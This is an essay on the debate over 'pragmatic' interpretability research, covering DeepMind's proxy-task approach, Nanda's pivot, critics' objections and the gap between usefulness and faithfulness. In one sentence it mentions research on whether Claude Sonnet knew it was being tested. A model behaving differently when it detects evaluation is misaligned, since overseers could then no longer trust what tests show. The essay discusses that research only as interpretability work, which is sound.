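In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now aims to solve specific safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested today and resemble the eventual goal. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. It still supports curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the result.

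Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet knew it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. According to Wiblin's account of an interview, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The case for practical tasks is strongest when there is no known correct answer to check an interpretation against. Researchers can convince themselves that an appealing interpretation of a latent is right, but it is harder to explain away a probe that performs worse than logistic regression.

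Critics think this standard selects the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to do the extra work of looking inside a network, then compete with baselines that don't. Research then survives if it beats the baselines, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. That is a fair argument for funding some research without a practical test, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular explanation is correct.

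Usefulness and faithfulness do not always go together. Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, but it reveals nothing about how the model represents a concept. A complete printout of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no participant in a simulation test could use it. A correct account of one small mechanism might also have no application until researchers understand the mechanisms around it. Losing to a baseline is therefore strong evidence that a method is not the best tool for a job, but much weaker evidence that its explanations are false.

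Tests on practical tasks need controls too. SAEs with random, frozen decoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on single-latent probing, so a good score there is weak evidence that training found the network's concepts. AxBench includes a word-count baseline for concept detection for a similar reason.
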